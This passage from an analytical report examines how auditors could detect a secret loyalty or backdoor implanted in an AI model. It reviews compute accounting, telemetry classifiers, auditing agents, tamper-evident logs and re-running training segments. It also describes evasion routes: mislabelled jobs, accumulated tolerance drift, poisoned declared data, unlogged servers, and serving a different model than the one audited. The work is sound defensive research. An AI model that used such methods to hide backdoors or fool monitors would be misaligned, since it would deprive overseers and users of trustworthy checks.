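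That is a strong assumption, because small balances benefit less from averaging. An error that cancels out across 1,390 racks can be large in one of them. If the error is above about 2.5%, the reference job falls below the detection limit of a rack-day, even if the auditor accepts all 25,000 false alarms.

*Athanor* shows how much the error depends on what the auditor compares. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available hours, so an auditor who counted only allocated hours could get totals that match almost exactly. But according to the chips' own utilization readings, they were computing for only about 75% of the available hours. That leaves about 600 GPU-hours in which a job held a chip that wasn't computing, enough for four reference jobs. Chips waiting for the longest answer in a batch during reinforcement learning account for 155 of those GPU-hours, and job startup accounts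 for about 90. The other 350 or so, more than 10% of all available hours, have no published explanation. Such a gap can arise without anyone hiding anything, but an auditor who checked the log against the chips' activity would face an error much larger than 1%.

Larger companies have the same difficulty. Kokolis and colleagues write that Meta had no reliable way to track the time spent on restarts and on repeating work after a failure across all its jobs.

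Ordinary accidents also produce large remainders more often than a normal distribution predicts. If a whole rack breaks down and nobody logs it for two hours, the balance is short by 144 GPU-hours, about the same as the reference job. At one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate Epoch AI used for the H100, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 17,500 failures a year. If 3% of them left a gap that large, the auditor would have more than 500 remainders a year to explain, even at the strictest threshold in the table. A small team could still handle one or two a day. A daily balance for each rack is therefore a workable way to find a job that someone ran outside the scheduler, if the auditor has trustworthy measurements for every rack.

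### Recognising training from the chips' readings

Balancing the hours in finer detail doesn't expose a job logged under a false label, because the hours still add up. The auditor needs to know what the chips were doing in those hours. GPU telemetry, the readings a chip produces as it runs, can partly show this without revealing the model or its data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that distinguishes training from other work. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips provide about once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Training and answering questions produce different patterns, partly because training needs about three times as much computation per token. The classifier summarises 30 seconds of readings in 166 numbers, such as averages and measures of rhythm. It then combines the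 votes of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, totalling 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were models answering requests or processing data, and 185 were unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

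A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare hidden training is. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs that involve no training, and one hidden training job. The classifier will almost certainly flag the hidden job, along with

1,000 × 3.06% ≈ 31

of the others. Only one flagged job in 32 is the one the auditor wants. In the study, more than 97% of what the classifier flagged really was training, but training made up most of the runs.

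This calculation treats the error rates as rates per job, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them per 30-second window, and an hour-long job contains 120 windows. If errors were independent, flagging every job with at least one suspicious window would flag about 98% of ordinary hour-long jobs, while flagging only jobs in which most windows looked like training would flag almost none of them. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work that resemble training throughout, so the true rate per job could be above or below 3%.

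The classifier is a useful check on jobs labelled as evaluations, because evaluations shouldn't update a model's weights. If it wrongly flagged 3.06% of jobs, the roughly 18,600 evaluations at Kalos would have produced about 570 false alarms in six months, or three a day. The auditor could dismiss most of them quickly because the jobs were far too small to implant a loyalty. The classifier can also be used on a cluster that only serves customers, where there should be no training at all. However, the auditor would then have to distinguish training from a service that handles many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari didn't test.

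They also tested at most eight GPUs at a time, while the reference job needs at least eleven H100s just to hold the model. They expect larger jobs to be easier to recognise, because chips that train a model together exchange data in a distinctive way. The results support this, since the classifier identified at least 99.6% of the disguised training they spread over several GPUs, but nobody has published a test on a cluster with several servers.

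Existing records may be too coarse for the method. Shanghai AI Laboratory stored its hardware readings every 15 seconds, which gives two readings per 30-second window instead of about 30. Storing more readings wouldn't be expensive. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 GPUs come to about 28 trillion a year. At four bytes each, they would take up about 110 terabytes, the size of about 140 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model.

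The larger problem is that an AI developer trains models constantly. In *Athanor*, training took 54% of the available GPU-hours, and a perfect classifier would have correctly flagged every training job. The auditor couldn't have learned from it whether anyone had declared a particular job, or whether the job taught the model to write better code or to favour a politician. An implant labelled as an ablation would pass, because the label implies training and the classifier would detect training.

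### Inspecting what a job taught the model

To find out what a training job did, someone has to look at its data or at the model it produced. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to an AI agent. They studied a different threat, in which an outside customer uses a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards, but the auditor's position is similar. For each fine-tuning job, the agent could read the dataset, question the model as it was before and after training, and run a set of harmful requests on both versions. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

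The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, and ran 20 separate audits of each. They chose difficult cases in which no single training example looked harmful. One of the eight was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when a trigger phrase appeared. The table shows how often the agent detected the harmful jobs, depending on what it had access to and how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

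| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

As in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, reading the data helped far more than questioning the models. The agent did best when it could use the data to decide how to question the model, for example by finding a likely trigger and adding it to the harmful requests.

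The 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with all its tools detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs, because one harmless job had a very high score.

None of the eight cases was a secret loyalty, so it is hard to say how well the agent would detect one. A loyalty trained on conversations as blatant as Lamerton and Roger's might be easier to spot than most of Egler and colleagues' cases. But their agent looked for a model that complies with dangerous requests, and its standard test was 330 such requests. A model that favours one politician in certain conversations could pass that test. There are also poisoned datasets that no monitor can read reliably. Banerjee and Aarne describe one from which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned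 examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked.

This method also requires the developer to keep the data and both versions of the model for every job an auditor might select. Engineers normally delete the weights from an ablation, which would leave the auditor with only the data. From the data alone, the agent detected less than a quarter of the harmful jobs at a 1% false alarm rate.

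### Sampling from a million jobs

An auditor who can't inspect every job might inspect a random sample. If only one job in the log is bad, her chance of picking it equals the share of jobs she picks. Meta's two research clusters received about 11,600 jobs a day, so they reached a million in less than three months. The next table assumes that she inspects each selected job with an agent as good as Egler and colleagues', and that every job but one is harmless.

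| Jobs inspected out of a million | Chance of picking the bad job | Chance of picking and recognising it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 6% | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | 56% | 10,000 |

Random sampling is therefore close to useless for finding a single implant job, but it works better if a developer has mislabelled many jobs. If 1,000 of the million jobs were mislabelled, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

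The auditor can improve her chances by picking GPU-hours at random instead of jobs and inspecting the job each hour belongs to, since larger jobs are then more likely to come up. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 4 million jobs that used about 150 million A100 GPU-hours, an average of about 38 each. The reference job would be 12 times as large. With 10,000 picks, her chance of hitting it rises from 0.25% to 2.9%. Financial auditors use the same method when they pick individual dollars from the accounts instead of invoices.

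She could also ignore all jobs smaller than the reference job, which used 440 GPU-hours. The log totals 150 million GPU-hours, so at most 340,000 jobs can have used that much, and the cut-off removes at least 91% of the jobs. The number left is probably much lower than 340,000, because a few very large jobs use much of the GPU time. But she would need to know how small an implant can be, and a smaller model or a simpler backdoor would fall below the cut-off.

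Neither approach shortens the list enough for people to read it. To do that, the auditor needs a reason to discard most of the training jobs regardless of their size. The most promising reason is that only a few of them produced weights that ended up in the released model.

### Who controls the records

Everything described so far relies on records from the developer's own machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed log of their use. Someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody does this. To guarantee that, they write, the chip would need a protected way to read its counters, a signature on every reading, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

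An independent meter could reveal some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt in the GPU's readings corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the plug. Individual readings typically differed from this relationship by 38 watts, so the comparison would reveal a busy GPU whose readings were forged to look idle, but not a small change. An auditor could make the same comparison with a meter on each rack, at the accuracy already described for electricity records.

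Monfared and colleagues propose a test in which the auditor sends the chip a computing puzzle at a random moment and times the answer, without relying on the chip's counters. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to respond, so the test could help the auditor check whether chips logged as idle really were. The researchers describe the results as indications of use, not proof, and the auditor can't tell from a slow answer what the other work was. The puzzles also take up computing time and power that the developer would rather use for its own work.

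The scheduler's log has the same weakness as the chips' counters. In Slurm, a command can later change certain fields, including the comment on a job. When Slurm keeps its records in a plain file, only the system's administrator can write to it by default. That stops an ordinary engineer from deleting an entry, but not the administrator or an executive who gives the administrator orders.

An insider who changes a colleague's job doesn't need to alter the log, because it will still show the colleague's name, the expected GPU-hours and the declared purpose. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had injected code and altered parameters. The case involved alleged sabotage, not a hidden loyalty.

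Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs, write-once storage, and a rule that several people must approve any dataset change or model release. A common way to make changes visible is to include in each new log entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do any that follow. The auditor only has to save the latest hash, a few dozen characters, from time to time. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow researchers down, which is one reason companies haven't adopted them.

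An engineer can enter a false label in a tamper-proof log, but he can't change it afterwards. If he called the job an ablation, an auditor can ask a year later which experiment it belonged to, what it was compared with and where the results are. He would have to produce an experiment that fits the recorded time, size and servers.

This protects much less against a company's leaders. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Executives could also have a job run on servers that don't report to the log, which would leave no entry to protect. To find that job, the auditor would need a complete list of the company's racks and her own meter on each one.

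## Re-running parts of training: checking how the weights came about

An auditor who starts from the released model and works backwards can ignore most of a developer's jobs. A secret loyalty reaches users only through the weights they use, so only the jobs that contributed to those weights matter. For Olmo 3, the final runs took about 1.5 million of the 8.3 million GPU-hours, and the auditor could ignore most of the rest without working out which ablations were real. An implant job run under a false label does harm only if an engineer puts its result into the released model, and then the model's recorded history has a gap or contains a false step.

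To find the fine-tuning job, the auditor asks for an unbroken chain of checkpoints from the start of training to release, with the code and data for each stretch between checkpoints. She then re-runs some stretches to check that each checkpoint follows from the one before. Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared runs and ruling out undeclared ones as separate problems. With a complete chain, she only has to rule out undeclared runs that contributed to this model.

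*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed re-running segments of training to check how the weights came about, as part of a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned this check into a protocol and tested it. Both papers adapt proof-of-learning, in which someone who claims to own a model proves it by showing how they trained the model.

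Shavit's system also includes a search that starts from the chips. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would match these snapshots to the developer's training records. In his examples, a chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. The reference job uses 5.8 GPU-days, so the chance that at least one snapshot is taken during it is 44%, and inspectors would then have to pick the right chip to inspect. Shavit writes that his framework does not apply to small-scale training. Working backwards from the model has no minimum job size.

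### Commitments, random draws and re-runs

For a model trained from scratch, the check has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor hashes of the code, the settings and the data, which fix these files without revealing them.
2. The developer calculates a seed from the hashes of the data. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data.
3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to a hash of each. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
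4. Once the developer has committed to every hash, the auditor draws some segments at random.
5. For each one, she loads the first checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares her result with the second checkpoint.

Without the seed, an attacker could train the disloyal model first, then search for harmless-looking data and an order for it that lead to the same weights. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, changing a single bit of the data reshuffles all of it, so the attacker can't steer the training towards a chosen result.

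If the auditor announces during training which segments it will re-run, a developer who knows there will be ten, and has already seen all ten, can fake the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, considered announcing them after each pass over the data, so that the developer could delete unneeded checkpoints.

Segments that are each correct can still come from different runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists "glue-ing" such segments together among the attacks a verifier must rule out. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each segment starts from the committed checkpoint that ended the previous one. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the developer hands over. A verifier can check these links just by comparing hashes. Nguyen and colleagues left these links out of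 their protocol and acknowledge that someone could therefore submit one run's records with another run's model.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch in a re-run segment as

error = distance from the re-run's result to the committed checkpoint ÷ distance the re-run moved the weights.

An error of zero means the two results match exactly, and an error of one means they differ by as much as training moved the weights over the whole segment. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance she set beforehand.

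### One false segment in a thousand

Suppose the chain for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has 1,000 equal segments, one of which is false. Each segment took about 30,800 GPU-hours, or just under two hours on Meta's 16,384 chips. The table is based on the price of $2 per GPU-hour and the assumption that a re-run always exposes a false segment.

| Segments re-run | Chance of finding the false one | GPU-hours | Cost |
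|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 308,000 | $0.6 million |
| 100 | 10% | 3.1 million | $6 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | 30.8 million | $62 million |

To be certain, the auditor has to repeat the whole run. As with job logs, sampling segments works much better against widespread fraud. For example, 29 draws give a 95% chance of catching someone who faked a tenth of the run. But an implant fits easily into one segment. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, ten draws would have hit a single tampered segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

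Su and colleagues use a financial penalty to compensate for the low odds of detection. In their system, a company that trains a model for someone else pays a deposit and loses it if a check fails. With a 1% chance of detection and the 0.5% chance of a false accusation that Su and colleagues assume, the deposit would have to be about 200 times what the company hopes to gain by cheating in order to deter it. That may be feasible when the gain is a few saved GPU-hours, but hardly when it is control over a widely used AI model.

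### The last stretch

The auditor can focus her checks on the last stages of training. Later training can weaken an implant, so an attacker has a reason to add it near the end, and these stages usually take the least compute to repeat.

DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.2% of the official total, and repeating all of it would cost about $10,000. Repeating the long-text stage as well would bring the total to 124,000 GPU-hours, or 4% of the official training. Both stages would then be checked in full rather than sampled, so if the re-runs are exact, an implant of 15 GPU-hours is as certain to show up as one of 1,500.

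Newer models go through more post-training. The final post-training runs for the Olmo 3 models took about 139,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the total for all their final training runs, and more than 80% of those hours went to reinforcement learning. An auditor could still repeat all of this post-training, but the cost would no longer be trivial.

If the developer declares that nothing happened between the last checkpoint and release, the auditor only has to compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. Companies may convert the weights to a more compact number format before release, but she can repeat the conversion. Each later update to the model adds another short stretch of training, which she can check in the same way.

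The attacker could respond by hiding his false segment in pretraining, where she checks only a sample. He would then need a loyalty that survives the rest of training. This is harder, but the sleeper-agent replications suggest it is possible.

### Tests with undeclared data

Choi and colleagues tried their protocol on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They simulated a developer who secretly trains on extra data by adding to one segment either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code.

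Re-running the altered segment revealed both additions, because the re-run ended much further from the reported checkpoint than repeated honest runs ended from each other. In a similar test on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, an addition of about 3% (one thirty-second) was also visible. The paper reports these results as distances over four or five random seeds and gives no detection rate.

Two tests that take less compute than re-running help the auditor decide which segments to re-run. One measures how far the weights moved in each segment, because extra training usually moves them further. The altered segments showed up as spikes in this measurement. An attacker could suppress the spike by replacing declared data with an equal amount of undeclared data, or by secretly lowering the learning rate.

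The other test uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the auditor checks 1% of each segment's data, she can tell whether the developer trained on the declared text at that point. This takes about 1.3% of the training compute. The test exposed checkpoints that the researchers had made up by averaging real ones, and it could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. But it can't reveal undeclared additions to the data, because the auditor doesn't have the extra texts to test.

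Choi and colleagues write that their protocol would not catch someone who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining were divided into 1,000 segments, each would contain 15.6 billion tokens. The reference job's 81 million tokens would be 0.5% of a segment, a sixth of the smallest addition they tested. To raise that share to one thirty-second, the smallest they tested, the developer would have to save about 6,000 checkpoints. The weights alone would take up nearly five petabytes, and the auditor would also need the optimizer's internal state for each checkpoint. Post-training involves far less text, so 81 million tokens would be a much larger share of a segment.

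### Why an honest re-run doesn't match exactly

Re-running part of the training avoids the errors of meters and utilization estimates but introduces rounding differences. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In 16-bit arithmetic, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 if the chip works from left to right. If it adds the −65,504 and the 1 first, it rounds their sum back to −65,504 and the result is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and a short calculation that comes out as 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.002 on another. Such differences grow over many steps of training.

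A tolerance wide enough to let honest runs pass can also let an implant pass. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much honest re-runs drift by repeating 50-step segments of training on small image classifiers. The largest error in an honest re-run was between 0.5% and 8.4% of the distance the weights moved. They set the tolerance at ten times that error, or between 5% and 84% of the distance. In one case, a segment passed although the training had stopped after 35 of its 50 steps. None of their models had more than about 500,000 parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

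The auditor would most like to know how this drift compares with the change in weights from a small fine-tuning job on a large language model, but there appears to be no published comparison. Choi and colleagues' test comes closest, but it used much smaller models and relatively larger additions. They also warn that changes too small to stand out in the overall distance could still insert a backdoor.

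Tolerances also let small deviations add up, even when the auditor checks every segment, because each re-run starts from the developer's checkpoint, which already contains any earlier deviation. Suppose the tolerance is 5% of the distance the weights move in a segment. An attacker could push the weights by 4% of that distance in each of 100 segments, always in the same direction. Every segment would pass, and the pushes would add up to four segments' worth of movement.

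Su and colleagues designed their check with this kind of attacker in mind. They compare gradients, the numbers the training software uses to adjust each weight, rather than measuring a single distance between two sets of weights. They look at the whole spread of differences so that a large deviation in a few places doesn't disappear in an average. They measured how much honest runs differ by repeating training steps on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. In tests on another 3,000 honest steps per model, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43%.

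They then simulated an attacker who knows the limits and tries to change particular predictions while staying within them. The attacker never succeeded against their method, but got past each of three earlier methods, including Choi and colleagues', in at least one setting. However, changing a few predictions is a different aim from implanting a loyalty, and the researchers don't claim to detect every deviation from the declared training.

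### Training that repeats exactly

If training were exactly repeatable, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero. She would compare the hash of her result with the committed hash and detect any undeclared change in a segment she re-ran, even a change to a single weight.

Repeating training exactly looked impractical for large models in 2023. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did it across three types of GPU by calculating in higher precision, rounding the results and recording the rounding decisions. However, their largest model had 117 million parameters, and Badash and colleagues point out that the records take up a lot of storage.

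The more direct solution is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them somewhat. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) puts the slowdown for matrix multiplication at about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a 61.5% loss of throughput for Thinking Machines Lab's first version, which covered answering prompts but not training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has since reported that DeepSeek's software gives bit-for-bit repeatable results in pretraining, post-training and use, with minimal loss of performance. This is the developer's own account, but it suggests that a frontier company can train this way.

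Exact repeats also help with reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover. The model writes its own training examples during training, so the developer can't commit to them in advance. But if text generation is repeatable, the developer can commit to the prompts and the random seed, and the auditor can regenerate the same answers from the checkpoint. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes software that makes the generating and training programs agree bit for bit, even when they divide the model among different numbers of chips. Tasks that use web searches or other outside tools remain a problem, because the tools may respond differently the second time. The developer would have to record the tools' responses, and the auditor would have to examine them like any other training data.

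When two results still differ, Badash and colleagues' software can help settle whether rounding caused the difference. It exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which chip did the original work. Ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat a training run, but she could use one to check a few disputed calculations.

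### Poisoned data passes the test

Re-running training can't expose an implant that comes from the declared data. If someone mixes poisoned conversations into a fine-tuning set before the developer commits to it, the auditor's re-run reproduces the loyalty, and the hashes match.

The auditor therefore has to examine the data too, but the commitments give her a complete list of what to read. An AI monitor could read all the post-training data. Even for pretraining, running an 8-billion-parameter monitor over all 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 170,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilization, or 0.6% of the GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B. However, the monitor might not recognise the poison, as the dataset that Banerjee and Aarne describe shows. The auditor also has to read the declared code, since a few lines could load extra data or alter the weights directly.

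A model's ancestors also include more than its chain of checkpoints. Engineers made one of the Olmo 3 models by merging two fine-tuned versions, so its history has two branches. Models that wrote training examples or scored answers also shaped the result, and someone could have tampered with those. If a developer starts from another company's open model, the chain goes back only to a file whose training nobody has checked.

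Customers who use a model over the internet can't see which weights produce the answers, so the company could show the auditor a clean model and serve customers a disloyal one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a model's calculations are identical when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips are all the same. An auditor could therefore sample real answers and check whether the audited weights produce them. She would need to know the exact instructions the model received, because a loyalty could come from a hidden prompt instead of the weights.

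### Developers' objections

The records are a company's weights, data and training code, which are its most valuable secrets. To protect them, Shavit proposes that the auditor first receive only hashes. The developer later loads the real files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the auditor learns only whether the checks succeeded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar arrangement. So far, such arrangements are mainly proposals. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to future work, and Su and colleagues' system doesn't protect the data during a check.

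A trusted cluster also has to be large enough. Repeating one pretraining segment of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 1,024 H100s for about 30 hours, and the auditor may have to divide the work among the chips as Meta did for the results to match exactly. An evaluator inside the company could use the developer's own machines, but executives who wanted to deceive her could have those machines return the expected hash. As a compromise, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the segment and save many more checkpoints, so that the stretches between them are small enough for the auditor to re-run on her own hardware. In *Verde* (2025), several parties carry out the same training and a referee settles any disagreement, which works as long as at least one of the parties is honest.

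Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Su and colleagues report an overhead of 14.3%. They cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000 by keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step. Nguyen and colleagues' full procedure takes more compute than training the model again, mainly because the verifier trains a second model to learn the normal training statistics. In their tests, the re-runs alone caught as many cheats as the full procedure, so an auditor could probably skip most of that computation. The auditor would still need some honest re-runs to set the tolerance, unless the training repeats exactly.

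Companies may also object to changing how they train. Choi and colleagues ask only for a fixed data order, fixed starting weights and a record of the seeds. Exact repeatability takes more engineering, but DeepSeek built it partly because it makes faults easier to find. Exact repeatability is harder to combine with systems like Google's, which keep a run going on fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the work differently can change the order in which numbers are added, so the developer would have to log every such change and the auditor would have to repeat it at the same step.
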